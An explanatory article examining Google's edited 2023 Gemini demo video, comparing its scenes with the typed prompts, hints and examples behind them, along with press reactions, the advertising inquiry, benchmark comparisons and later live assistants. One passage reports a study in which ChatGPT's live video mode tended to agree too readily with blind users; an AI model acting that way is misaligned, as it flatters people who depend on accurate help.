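# Google's edited "Hands-on with Gemini" video and what staged AI demos show

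## What the video showed and how it was made

Google released *Hands-on with Gemini*, a six-minute promotional video, on 6 December 2023, the day it launched its Gemini family of AI models. In the video, an AI seems to watch a person's hands on a table and chat with the person about what they are doing. Google's staff created this exchange without a live conversation, by giving the model still images and typed text, shortening its written replies and adding a synthetic voice.

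### The launch

By December 2023, Google was a year behind OpenAI, which had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's first response, a chatbot named Bard, made a factual error in a February 2023 advertisement. It credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a European telescope took in 2004. RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. Its shares fell by as much as 9% in one day, after the error came out and a company event failed to impress. CNBC's *Google faces controversy over edited Gemini AI demo video* (2023) reported that Google employees had called the Bard demonstration "rushed, botched". Citing the news site The Information, CNBC also reported that Google scrapped a set of in-person events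 for Gemini and settled on a virtual launch. Google therefore presented Gemini through blog posts and videos instead of on stage.

In *Introducing Gemini*, the heads of Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced three sizes of model (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023). Nano was for phones, Pro for a wide range of tasks, and Ultra, the largest, for the most complex tasks. Google put a version of Pro into Bard that day and made Pro available to developers from 13 December, but held Ultra back until "early next year" while it finished safety checks. Google didn't say in the video which size it had used. TechCrunch and the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson both thought it was probably Ultra. If they were right, almost nobody outside Google could try the scenes on the same model.

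A *multimodal model* takes in more than one kind of input, such as text and images. A *prompt* is the input someone gives a model; here it means typed text, with or without images. *Latency* is the delay between a prompt and the model's reply. *Few-shot prompting* means putting worked examples of a task into the prompt before asking the model to do it. The model continues the pattern in the examples without being retrained. In *How it's Made*, Google's post explaining the video, Alexander Chen (2023) described all prompting in roughly this way, as giving the model an input and having it predict what might come next.

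### What viewers saw and heard

After an opening caption, the screen splits. Pixel Envy's *Google’s Tricky Gemini Demo* describes filmed footage on the left and Gemini's seemingly live interpretation on the right, while a human voice and a robotic one converse.

In the first and longest scene, the presenter draws a squiggle on paper and the voice says it sees a squiggly line. As the drawing develops, the voice guesses that it is a bird, then, once there is water under it, a duck. The presenter colours the duck blue and brings out a blue rubber duck, to which the voice responds, "What the quack?" When asked whether the toy will float, the voice is unsure what it is made of. The presenter squeezes it, and the voice replies, "Oh, if it's squeaking, it's definitely going to float." Boing Boing (2023) transcribed the dialogue on launch day and took the conversation at face value.

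The voice then gives the word for "duck" in several languages and explains the tone of the Mandarin one. The presenter lays out a world map, and a guessing game about countries follows. The presenter then crumples the map into a ball, hides it under one of three cups and shuffles them, and the voice picks the right cup. The video also shows hand gestures, a vanishing coin, a dot-to-dot crab that the voice names before anyone has joined the dots, sketches of planets and a choice between two cars. Business Today's *What the duck! Google Gemini multi-modal demo is freaky* (2023) also listed a choice between an orange and a cookie as a snack, and the constellation Gemini at the end. Google later retitled the video *The capabilities of multimodal AI* (2023), and the chapter list under that title divides it into nine parts after the introduction, three of which last less than half a minute.

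Notices in the video and its YouTube description qualified what it showed, but none mentioned typing. In the opening caption, Google said it had been filming tests of Gemini, "showing it a series of images" and asking it to reason about them. Another note at the start, which the law firm Kelley Drye transcribed, read "Sequences shortened throughout." The fullest notice was in the YouTube description, which said "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity." Directly above that line, Google linked to Chen's post and invited viewers to explore "our prompting approaches". YouTube folds long descriptions, so viewers had to click "more" to see either the latency notice or the link.

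### From footage to prompts

Google's spokespeople later said that the team had filmed a pair of hands doing various things, taken still frames from the footage and given them to Gemini with typed text. *Google's best Gemini AI demo video was fabricated* (2023), an Ars Technica report reprinted by the site Creative Collaboration, adds that Google picked the best exchanges and edited them together with voice synthesis. Google said the presenter's lines were "real excerpts from the actual prompts". *Gemini Multimodal Launch*, a personal account by a member of the small team behind the video, calls them "abridged versions" of what the model received and acknowledges that the video left this unclear.

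Chen's post prints a number of prompts and replies, which show how much the abridging removed. The table compares them with the scenes in the video. Its last row relies on the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, because Chen's post does not cover the rubber duck. Google made every scene using typed text and still images instead of speech and video, so the last column lists only additional differences.

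| Scene | In the video | Behind the video | Further difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | A hand silently makes gestures; the voice names the game | All three gestures shown together, with "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." | Hint |
| Planets | The presenter asks whether the sun, Saturn and Earth are in the correct order | The typed question continues: "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning." | Hint |
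| Cars | "Based on their design, which of these would go faster?" | The typed question asks which car is "more aerodynamic", left or right, and requests "specific visual details" | Hint |
| Coin trick | The voice works out the sleight of hand | Stills and five typed questions in turn, the last asking how the coin disappeared | Hints |
| Cups | The voice finds the ball after a shuffle | Written rules, the ball's starting place and two solved swaps, then a third swap to solve | Supplied examples |
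| Map game | The voice invents a guessing game on request | Written rules, plus a sample round with a wrong and a right guess | Supplied examples; initiative |
| Rubber duck | The presenter squeezes the toy and the voice draws a conclusion from the squeak | A still of the duck and a question about its material, then text explaining that it squeaks | A sound turned into text |

The change of input mode matters because Google's staff did part of the task when they prepared the input. A shuffle of three cups is one continuous movement, but the staff cut it into steps, each with its own images of one swap, so the model did not have to notice where one swap ended and the next began. The typed prompt also identified the squeak and connected it with the toy, which a listener has to do for themselves.

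The only figure for Gemini's speed comes from a second clip, which Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and co-lead of Gemini, posted on 7 December. It showed the model responding to a still image and typed text, and Android Authority timed the wait for a reply at about four to five seconds. That is fast enough to be useful, but a pause that long after every remark would have made the conversation in the video very different.

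Hints account for most of the rest. Chen's post opens with the hand gestures shown one at a time. The model described the open palm as a right hand with its fingers spread and two extended fingers as the common symbol for the number two. For the fist, it answered, "A person knocking on a wooden door." It named rock, paper, scissors only when Chen showed the three gestures together and added that they belonged to a game. The grouping and the hint came in the same prompt, so it is unclear which made the difference or whether the model needed both. The video shows no sign of the grouping or the hint.

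The wording of the car question can also give a hint, though a less obvious one. Asking which car is more aerodynamic names the property that matters, while asking which would go faster leaves the listener to work out that shape is what counts. In the coin trick, the model got help in stages. It first said the coin was in the right hand, then reported it gone, then gave a summary in which the coin "disappeared". It answered "The coin was palmed" after Chen asked outright for an explanation.

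Chen's cup prompts use few-shot prompting. They number the positions 1 to 3 from left to right and record the contents as a line of text, beginning with "empty, empty, ball". The first example pairs images of a swap with the words "Swap: 2 and 3" and the new state, "empty, ball, empty". The second does the same for cups 1 and 2, which brings the ball to the left. The prompt then shows images of a third swap with the label left blank. The model correctly filled in "1 and 3" and updated the state to "empty, empty, ball". TechCrunch wrote that Google had to train the model, if quickly, to perform the trick. That is a fair description of the effort, but "train" is loose as a technical term because the examples were in the prompt and did not change the model.

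The model had to recognise from stills which two cups had changed places and then work out where the ball was, a real task but a narrower one than tracking a ball by eye. Three cups allow only three swaps, so a blind guess at the pair would be right one time in three, and a single success is weak evidence. Chen wrote that the model "won't always get this challenge right", and a swap of two empty cups sometimes misled it. He did not say how often it succeeded or failed.

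The post's preview of image generation also relied on supplied examples. Chen showed the model blue and yellow yarn along with three ideas for crochet animals, each with a picture, and then asked for ideas for blue and pink yarn. The model suggested a pig, an octopus and a bunny, with an image of each. Chen noted that the first public version of Gemini would not include this feature.

The map game also differs in who came up with the idea. In the video, the presenter asks Gemini to "come up with a game idea" from what it sees, and the voice proposes "guess the country". In Chen's version, he typed instructions for the model to think of a country and give a clue that fits only one, while the player points at a map. He included a sample round about Greenland, with Canada as the wrong guess. The model then wrote its own clue, about kangaroos and koalas, and correctly judged a finger on Brazil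 to be wrong and a finger on Australia to be right. The BBC concluded that the AI did not invent the game at all, which is plainly true of the exchange Chen published.

### What the post leaves out

This is harder to establish for the video. Chen promised to explore "some of" the prompting approaches behind it, but his post doesn't include a full log of prompts and replies or the number of attempts each scene took. It also omits the drawing of the duck, the scene that opens the video and did much to make it famous. TechCrunch's writer began to doubt that sequence because of this omission. The post also leaves out the dot-to-dot crab, the translations and the constellation.

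Some of the printed prompts also appear not to be the ones behind the finished scenes. Google said that the presenter's lines were excerpts from real prompts, but Chen's typed version doesn't include the spoken question about the cars or the request for a game idea. In the gesture scene, the voice exclaims "I know what you're doing!" before it names the game. That exclamation isn't in Chen's printed reply, and shortening the reply could not have added it. Either Google's statement was loose or the company had prompts and replies that it did not publish. Vinyals's clip supports the second explanation, at least for the planets. His prompt left out the hint about distance from the sun, as TechCrunch noted in an update, but began by telling the model that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects. So Google had at least two prompts that led to the same answer, each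 giving the model a different kind of help. Gemini may have proposed a map game when asked in some unpublished exchange, but nothing Google published shows this.

### The order of events

Google itself published the typed prompts on launch day, though some accounts imply that reporters uncovered them. Chen's post is dated 6 December, the BBC found that it went up at the same time as the video, and Vinyals, writing on 7 December, referred to it as the previous day's post. Chen wrote it as a starter guide for developers who wanted to try their own prompts. A careful reader could work out from it that the video's conversation had not happened as shown, but Chen never said so explicitly.

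Olson asked Google about the video for her Bloomberg column, and a spokesperson answered that the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". TechCrunch, writing the day after the launch, credited her with being first to report the discrepancy, while CNBC credited The Information with pointing it out earlier. Her column made the discrepancy widely known, but by then the video had already passed a million views. On Friday 8 December, after several requests from CNBC, Google described the video as "an illustrative depiction of the possibilities of interacting with Gemini".

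## Whether viewers were misled

Within days of the launch, Google and its critics agreed that Gemini had produced the replies, that it had worked from still images and typed text, and that Google had published an explanation on launch day. They disagreed about whether Google's notices corrected the impression the footage gave.

### The critics' case

Olson called the video "a feat in spin". She argued that Google seemed to be suggesting a person could have a smooth spoken conversation with Gemini while it watched and responded in real time, though no such conversation had taken place. She also objected that Google had not named the model, and saw "fudging such details" as part of a wider marketing effort, timed to exploit the recent turmoil at OpenAI, whose board had briefly removed its chief executive. The cup trick and the early guess at the crab still impressed her, and she wrote that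 they hinted at reasoning that other AI models lacked.

Devin Coldewey of TechCrunch wrote that the video misled viewers about Gemini's speed, its accuracy and the "fundamental mode of interaction". Google had cut the pauses, which made Gemini look faster. On accuracy, he asked whether Gemini had put the planets in order by itself or had first got them wrong and needed help to produce an answer fit for a video, which viewers had no way to tell. On the mode of interaction, he compared the two versions of rock, paper, scissors. The video shows "an intuitive, wordless evaluation", while the published prompts show an "engineered and heavily hinted interaction". Coldewey considered these different achievements, so Google could not present the first as a shortened version of the second.

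That argument is a reply to the most natural defence of the video, that Google only tidied it up. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* argued that Gemini still did the reasoning, and that Google had left out only the steps that turn speech into text and video into stills. Leaving out those steps alone would have been a fairly minor edit, because other software can handle both. But Google's staff also gave the model hints and solved examples, which a speech recogniser would not have added.

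The title made things worse because, in technology journalism, a "hands-on" is an account by someone who has used the product. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* compared the video with a hands-on for a phone, which should show how the phone works. Google also said the video showed "our favorite interactions", and Coldewey took this to mean that its staff had really had the interactions on screen. He thought one sentence at the start could have prevented the complaint: "This is a stylized representation of interactions our researchers tested." He wrote that people expect such videos to be half aspirational and that nobody would have minded.

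He is probably right about the live conversation. But the label would not have disclosed the hints, so his complaint about accuracy would still have applied.

Defenders can also point out that companies routinely edit their product demos. Windows Central replied that two wrongs don't make a right, which is fair, but viewers who know about the practice can allow for it. A better reply is that several people who knew the practice well still guessed wrong about what Google had edited. Coldewey, for example, had assumed that Google had skipped "a hesitation here and an overlong answer there".

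Some of the criticism went too far. The technology site BGR wrote that Google "showed off a product that doesn't exist", or one with greatly exaggerated capabilities. The first description fits the talking assistant in the video, but the model behind it existed. Coldewey used "faked" in his headline and kept it after a Google spokesperson asked him to change it, though he had at first doubted whether such harsh language was justified. He accepted that Gemini did appear to have generated the responses.

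### Staff, developers and investors

Some Google employees also criticised the video internally, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023), which drew on Bloomberg and The Information. One employee said it gave an unrealistic picture of how easy it was to get impressive results from Gemini. Others shared memes about the gap between the video and the real system. These accounts are second-hand and don't indicate how many people complained. Still, the employee's point is close to Coldewey's criticism that the video hid the work that went into the prompts.

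Developers reacted badly to the video, which Google said it had made to inspire them. According to TheWrap's *Google's Gemini Marketing Trick*, it stayed on the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, throughout Thursday 7 December. "I was fooled," one user wrote, adding that a "hype video with what-ifs" would have been different. Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow, replied to Vinyals's defence of the video with "Ah, the age-old art of deceptive demos" and told Google that it "should have made this abundantly clear".

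Alphabet's shares rose 5.31% that Thursday, adding about $80 billion to the company's value, as Lahiri (2023) reported for Euronews. But Google had announced a family of models the day before, along with test results that put the largest ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4, so we can't tell from the rise what investors thought of the video.

### Google's defence

Google never disputed how it had made the video. When Bloomberg asked, a spokesperson said it was made using still frames and text prompts, and Google confirmed this to the BBC. It also told the BBC that the video "shows real prompts and outputs from Gemini" and that it wanted to show the range of the model's capabilities. It told TechCrunch that it had made "a few edits" and had been "upfront and transparent" about them. Coldewey accepted that the outputs were real but not that Google had been transparent.

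Vinyals made the fullest defence in his post of 7 December. He wrote that all the prompts and outputs were "real, shortened for brevity", and that the video "illustrates what the multimodal user experiences built with Gemini could look like", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google draws criticism for demo video of its new Gemini large language* (2023). The Decoder reported that Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg the duck-drawing demo was still at the research stage and not yet in Google's products.

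Sissie Hsiao, who ran Google Assistant and Bard, went further at a Fortune conference in San Francisco on 11 December, saying that the video was "completely real", as were all the prompts and responses (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She said Google had shortened parts of the video and had disclosed this in the video itself.

These defences aren't quite consistent. When Vinyals wrote "could look like", he conceded that the conversation was an illustration. So did Google when it told CNBC that the video was an "illustrative depiction", based on real prompts and outputs from testing. Hsiao conceded only that Google had made cuts. She may well have been right that the individual prompts and responses were genuine, but an editor can assemble those into a conversation that never happened, so "completely real" is a poor description of the video.

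Google's best argument is that it published its method on the first day and linked to an explanation beneath the video, which a company determined to hide the method would hardly have done. Morphy, in *Outcry ensues after Google edits Gemini AI demo video*, cited the latency notice and Chen's post as signs that Google was not trying, "or at least trying very hard", to deceive anyone, though she also found it hard to say whether the company had been deliberately deceptive. These disclosures are good evidence about Google's intentions but weaker evidence about the effect on viewers, who can be misled even if nobody meant to mislead them.

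The argument is also stronger for developers than for everyone else. A developer who wanted to build something with Gemini had a reason to open a guide to prompting. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also shared the video on X for people who were asking what Gemini was, and told them that the best way to understand its capabilities was to "see them in action". His post, as reproduced by Tom's Hardware, had no latency notice and no link to Chen's explanation, so people who saw the video there had only its captions to rely on. Pichai also presented the video as showing what Gemini could do, without suggesting that it illustrated what developers might one day build.

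### What each notice corrected

Whether the notices were adequate depends on what a viewer who had read them would still have believed.

In the opening caption, Google wrote that it had been capturing footage and showing Gemini a series of images. Read very literally, this discloses the use of stills. But a video is also a series of images, and the mention of footage makes it easy to assume that Gemini was watching it. The caption also left out how Google had put its questions to the model, so viewers who heard someone ask them aloud had no reason to think that anyone had typed them.

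Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, quoted this caption and the latency notice, and said he had still expected "a real experience albeit sped up". He wrote that, on the most literal reading of the caption, Google "did not lie, but that does not mean it was fully honest". He said he felt "cheated", and that he would have been just as amazed if Google had first shown Gemini processing a still frame in real time, with its actual output, and then the simplified version.

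The on-screen note "Sequences shortened throughout" disclosed only that the interactions had taken longer than shown. It may even have strengthened the main false impression, that Gemini was holding a spoken conversation, because viewers who took the note seriously would have pictured a slower version of that conversation.

The latency notice in the YouTube description has the same weakness, since it suggests a live exchange with the waiting removed. In it, Google disclosed only that it had shortened Gemini's outputs, but Vinyals wrote the next day that the prompts had been shortened too. The omission matters because cutting a hint from a question makes the model seem to have worked out more than it did, whereas viewers can still get a fair idea of what it worked out from a trimmed answer. The on-screen note about shortened sequences could perhaps be read as covering the prompts, but few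 viewers would have guessed that the missing words included clues.

Chen's post corrected far more. Anyone who followed the link would have seen that several scenes relied on typed text and still images, along with the hints and examples. They could still have believed that the duck scene happened live, because Chen did not cover it. A casual reader could also have taken his starter guide for a tutorial inspired by the video rather than an account of how Google made it.

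Google said that the video showed "some of our favorite interactions", so viewers could tell that it had selected them, but it did not say how often Gemini had failed. The closest it came was Chen's remark about the cup game, which appeared outside the video.

The critics are right that a viewer who read everything on the screen, and even the latency notice, could reasonably still have believed that a person had talked to Gemini while it watched. Google also had a better description available. It later called the video an "illustrative depiction," which is close to the label Coldewey had proposed, but none of the launch notices contained anything like it.

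The evidence of what viewers believed is anecdotal. Heer, Coldewey and the Hacker News user all said they had misread the video, and Boing Boing reported the conversation as genuine. They all follow technology closely, so people who don't were probably at least as easy to mislead. But people who felt fooled had more reason to write about the video than people who dismissed it as an advertisement.

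### The National Advertising Division inquiry

The National Advertising Division (NAD) later opened an inquiry into the question through its routine monitoring, which includes advertising for fast-developing technologies. NAD is a self-regulatory body for US advertising run by the non-profit BBB National Programs. It announced the outcome on 12 September 2024, nine months after the launch.

According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), NAD asked whether the video accurately showed how and how quickly Gemini responded to voice and video prompts. The mode of interaction and the speed were also two of Coldewey's three complaints. The announcement does not mention hints or the selection of the best exchanges.

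Google agreed to unlist the standalone video, which had appeared on YouTube and on Gemini's landing page, and not to post it on other channels. It said it was "pleased to accept NAD's resolution of this matter."

Google unlisted the video but did not delete it. Unlisting only removed it from search results, and BBB National Programs specified that people could still watch it alongside the post explaining how Google had made it. Chen's post still has a YouTube link just below the paragraph that introduces the demo.

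NAD closed the case without reviewing the claims on their merits, so it did not decide whether the video was misleading. The second error, saying that NAD found it misleading, is understandable because NAD also said that it would treat the claims "for compliance purposes" as though it had recommended that Google discontinue them. That statement covers only how NAD will handle the claims if they come up again.

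The settlement gives some indication of what concerned NAD. Kelley Drye reported that NAD was not worried that people who saw the video together with Chen's post would be misled. Google had linked the two from the start, but only in the collapsed description. Under the agreement, viewers would find the video and the explanation in the same place. Kelley Drye's lawyers also offered what they called "educated guesses" about NAD's thinking, including that advertisers must at least clearly disclose material edits.

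Even with the two side by side, readers have to infer that the spoken conversation never took place, though the video's title no longer includes "hands-on".

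## What Gemini could do in December 2023, and what came later

Google's most direct evidence that Gemini could do some of what the video showed was Vinyals's clip of the planets question. Android Authority timed Gemini's reply in the clip at four to five seconds.

The clip confirms that Gemini could answer a question about a picture fairly quickly. The Decoder concluded from it that Gemini had the underlying abilities a live assistant would need, and found this unsurprising because GPT-4 with vision already had them. That is reasonable, but a live assistant also has to listen, keep up with a moving scene and judge when to speak, and the clip tested none of these. It also showed only one exchange, about planets, so it isn't evidence of how Gemini handled the coin trick or the cups.

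### How Gemini took in video

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), explains that the models took in video as a sequence of still frames, which could appear alongside text or audio in the same prompt. For its video tests, Google sampled 16 equally spaced frames from each clip. Many of the complaints about the hands-on video centred on its use of stills, but this was not in itself deceptive, because Gemini would have worked from stills even if Google had given it the whole film.

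Who chose the images matters more. In the tests, a fixed rule picked frames regardless of what was happening, so some could have caught a hand halfway through a movement or missed the movement. For the demo, people who already knew the answer prepared the images, so the model did not have to find the moments that mattered.

In December 2023, the Gemini models could take in spoken questions directly as audio, but they needed separate software to reply aloud. The technical report includes an example in which someone making an omelette sends photographs and asks questions aloud. Gemini first replies that the omelette is almost ready, then explains that the eggs are still runny. This is closer to the conversation in the video than anything in Chen's post, but the cook sends one question at a time, and Gemini answers in text because it could produce only text and images. Google had not yet evaluated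 Ultra, the largest model, on audio, and it had published nothing that showed Gemini responding continuously to a live camera.

Gemini Ultra's test results were good for their time. On the Perception Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, Ultra scored 54.7%, against 46.3% for the best earlier system Google listed, though it still got nearly half the questions wrong.

On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Google reported that Ultra scored 62.4%, more than five percentage points ahead of the previous best model, GPT-4 with vision. Ultra got that score by answering each question 32 times and taking the majority answer, while GPT-4 answered once. With one attempt each, Ultra scored 59.4% and GPT-4 56.8%, a lead of 2.6 points. GPT-4 was ahead on the science questions.

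### The MMLU comparison

The same kind of mismatch caused a bigger argument over MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Google announced that Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on it, scoring 90.04% against the experts' estimated 89.8%. It gave the previous best result as GPT-4's 86.4%.

OpenAI had obtained the GPT-4 score by including five examples in the prompt. For Ultra, Google had the model work through each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the 32 attempts agreed, Google counted their shared answer. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave without writing out any reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement using a separate batch of questions.

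The technical report contains the scores for both models under both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 sampled chains of reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Ultra leads GPT-4 by 2.75 points with the elaborate method but trails it by 2.7 points when both models get five examples. The extra sampling added more than six points to Ultra's score and less than one to GPT-4's.

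The Decoder called Google's presentation of the results misleading and argued that Google had tried "at all costs" to portray Gemini as superior when the two models were probably about equal. I would not dismiss the elaborate method, because Google also ran GPT-4 through it and Ultra still won. But a fair headline would have used scores from a single row of the table, and Google compared Ultra's score from one row with GPT-4's from the other.

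This resembles the case of the video. The score was real, but Google had obtained it under favourable conditions, and readers had to look further to find out how much those conditions had helped. The disclosure was better here, though, because the technical report showed all four numbers side by side.

### What outsiders found

Outsiders could not test Ultra in December 2023, so some tried Google's examples on other models. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) reproduced a test by Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, in which GPT-4 identified the duck drawing. DailyAI concluded that Google had demonstrated something GPT-4 had been able to do for months. In the Ars Technica report, which Assembly reprinted, Benj Edwards similarly judged Gemini's image recognition "roughly on par" with that of GPT-4 with vision, and called it "nothing to sneeze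 at".

Edwards also gave a technical reason to doubt that the conversation was live. Processing images and text with such large models took so much computing power that interpreting video in real time was largely impractical. He said this was one of the clues that first made AI experts suspicious.

DailyAI also asked Bard the car question, and Bard picked the wrong car. Bard was running a version of Pro, the middle-sized model, so its mistake is weak evidence about Ultra. But it gives some idea of what the public could expect from Gemini that week.

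Google released Ultra in February 2024 as part of a paid service, Gemini Advanced. Understanding AI's review, *Gemini Advanced is not that advanced*, called it "pretty good" but found no task on which it clearly beat ChatGPT and several on which it did worse.

Some of the failures involved the kind of visual reasoning Google had advertised. The technical report opens with an example in which Gemini checks a student's handwritten solution to a physics problem about a skier. The reviewer drew his own problem, with two people on a seesaw. Alice weighed twice as much as Arthur, but Arthur sat three times as far from the middle, so the seesaw should tilt towards him. Gemini got this wrong in all four attempts, while ChatGPT got it right in all four. Gemini sometimes swapped the two distances, and once it read them correctly but reached the wrong conclusion.

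It also counted six apples in a photograph of eight. When shown five pieces of fruit, it kept answering that there were four, and its explanation for the discrepancy referred to slices that weren't there.

These tests were informal, and the reviewer chose puzzles he thought might trip up a language model. But he repeated several of them, which Google had not reported doing for any scene in the video. The results suggest that Ultra could often understand a picture but was much less reliable than a viewer of the video would have guessed.

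### Live demonstrations in May 2024

About five months later, OpenAI and Google demonstrated the kind of interaction shown in the video. On 13 May 2024, OpenAI introduced its new model GPT-4o in a livestream, where presenters talked to it and showed it things through a phone camera. The next day, at its I/O developer conference, Google presented Project Astra, a research prototype of an assistant that can see and hear.

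This time Google explained how it had filmed the demonstrations. On its *Project Astra* page, Google DeepMind says it recorded every one "in one continuous take, in real-time", on a phone or a pair of prototype glasses. A single take rules out the main edits of 2023, which were cutting pauses and joining separate exchanges into one conversation.

Astra also did several things itself that Google's staff had done by hand. It continuously encoded video frames, combined them with speech into a timeline of events, and stored information for quick recall. Google DeepMind called reducing the response time to a conversational level "a difficult engineering challenge". The pauses Google cut from the 2023 video therefore reflected a technical problem that the company had yet to solve.

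Journalists at the conference could try Astra themselves. Tom's Guide's *I just played Pictionary with Google's Project Astra* describes a set-up much like the one in the 2023 video, with a fixed camera pointing down at a table, plus a touchscreen for drawing. Its journalist drew BB-8, a ball-shaped robot from *Star Wars*, and Astra named it. Another reporter asked Astra to read a tattoo on their forearm and say which television show it referred to. Astra first guessed *Game of Thrones*, then correctly said *Battlestar Galactica*. The tattoo was the more informative test because Google had chosen the room and the games but could hardly have prepared for the tattoo.

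In *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*, Gartenberg (2024) described a drawing game even closer to the duck scene. Astra did not guess from a circle alone, recognised a stick figure as he added lines, and guessed Hamlet when the figure was holding up a skull. Gartenberg was a Google employee writing on the company's blog, so his account deserves less weight, but it fits what Tom's Guide reported.

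Astra ran on Gemini 1.5, a newer model, so its performance doesn't show that the December model could have done the same with a live camera. Google had said that Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in up to a million tokens, the small units into which models divide their input, while the first Gemini models could take in about 32,000. Because video enters the model as frames, the newer model could take in far more of it. Google had also built the software that handled the live feed. Astra's success is good evidence that the 2023 video was a sensible forecast, which is roughly how Vinyals had defended it, but Google had presented it as though it were a test.

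Some of the video's critics had made the opposite mistake. In December 2023, DailyAI asked whether AI was "hitting a ceiling", reasoning that if Google's experts could only match GPT-4, there might not be much further to go. This was one of several possibilities it raised, including that Google was struggling to catch up. Four months after the launch, Gizmodo's *Google's Gemini Demo* called the demo "still nowhere close to reality". That was a fair description of what customers could use, but as a judgement of how far away the technology was, it was out of date within a few weeks.

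### From prototype to product

The public had to wait longer, until about a year and a half after the video, to point a phone at a drawing and talk about it with Gemini. Gemini Live, the spoken mode of Google's Gemini app, at first let people talk to the model instead of typing. On 20 May 2025, Pichai (2025) announced in *Google I/O 2025* that it now included Astra's camera and screen sharing. Android users already had the feature, and iPhone users began to get it free that day.

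Even then, Gemini worked from still images. According to Google Cloud's developer guide *Send audio and video streams*, the live service takes video as separate images, one per second. The sample program takes a picture from the webcam, sends it, waits a second and repeats. Sound goes back and forth at the same time, and the user can interrupt. The most important change since 2023 is that frames are captured at a fixed interval, so nobody has to know in advance which moments matter.

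Google introduced the current version, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) gives Google's figure of 0.39 seconds before the first sound of a reply, less than a third of its predecessor's time in September. Vinyals's clip showed a wait of four to five seconds for a written answer. The two measurements aren't quite comparable, but the newer pause is short enough for the sort of conversation Google had created by editing.

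The new version is available in the Gemini app, in Google Search and on Samsung's smart glasses, among other places. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) also lists "proactive video", which McNeal reported is for developers. The name suggests that the assistant can comment on what it sees without being asked, as the voice in the 2023 video did when the presenter silently made hand gestures.

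Reviewers have warmed to Gemini Live too. In June, Snyder (2026), in *I barely use Gemini's default chatbot after trying the new Gemini Live*, called it "finally useful for everyday queries". Unlike in a demo, people now point the camera at their own homes. Schenck (2026), in *Google could be working on an incognito upgrade for Gemini Live*, noted that Google normally archives this video in their account activity, and found signs that it was developing a mode that would not.

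Speed and availability don't measure how well these assistants understand what they see. The most relevant user study, *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), tested OpenAI's equivalent with blind and visually impaired people in scenarios based on everyday tasks. The participants got useful help through conversation, but ChatGPT had trouble giving precise directions and describing events as they happened. It misremembered what it had seen and where things were, and it sometimes relied on general knowledge instead of what was in front of the camera. It also tended to agree too readily, and often responded as if its users could see. A demo by a sighted presenter at a tidy table would have revealed few of these problems.

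### The cup game, three years on

Liu and Lee (2026) directly tested the task shown in one scene of the video. Their paper, *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, examined whether AI models could use video, without hints, to follow a ball hidden under one of several shuffled cups.

Liu and Lee began with the Perception Test, which includes clips of the cup-swapping game. Gemini 3 Pro, a much later model than the one in the 2023 video, scored 80% on those clips. But in many of them the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so the model could find the right cup from a single frame. Liu and Lee then kept only the clips with three identical cups and at least one swap. Gemini's score fell to about 31%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

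They then made 100 videos, half with cups and half with face-down cards. Each showed three identical objects and five swaps. Each swap lasted two seconds, so even a model that sampled one frame per second had enough information to follow it. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% correctly, and every other existing model they tested was also close to chance. Gemini often wrote a logical list of swaps, but the list named the wrong cups or included swaps that never happened. When nothing moved and the researchers asked where the ball was at the end, Gemini often described a series of moves anyway.

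Help with the swaps makes a large difference. Liu and Lee pointed to another set of videos in which on-screen arrows mark each swap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model, scored 56% on those but stayed near chance on the videos without arrows. Chen's cup prompts had helped the 2023 model in a similar way.

The weakness is also fixable. Liu and Lee trained another model, Molmo2, to write down the path of the hidden object before answering, and it got more than 90% right. They published their results in March 2026, before Gemini 4 came out, so Google's current models may do better than Gemini 3 Pro did.

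The results are still evidence of what Gemini could do in 2023. Astra could not show that the first Gemini was able to hold a live conversation, because a later model may have gained abilities that the earlier one lacked. But if Gemini 3 Pro, a later and generally stronger model, could not follow three identical cups in an ordinary video, the model Google used in 2023 almost certainly couldn't either, and the cup scene depended on help that the video left out.

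## What a staged AI demonstration can and cannot prove

A demonstration of a system is *staged* if someone has prepared, selected or edited its inputs, timing or results. Almost every product demo fits that definition, including honest ones, so calling the Gemini video staged doesn't settle how much viewers could learn from it.

### Illustration or evidence

One view is that a demo is an illustration and viewers should discount it. Android Authority wrote that companies edit their demos more often than people think, and that viewers should take only demos performed for a live audience at face value. It compared the Gemini video with the sample photos that phone makers show on stage, which sometimes turn out to have been made with extra equipment and talent. It added that most people have learned to ignore such photos.

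The best argument for this view is that raw footage can mislead too. A prototype may be slow only because nobody has tuned it yet, or it may need set-up commands that a finished product would hide. An edited film can show developers what a technology is for before it is ready, and Google later released roughly what the 2023 video showed.

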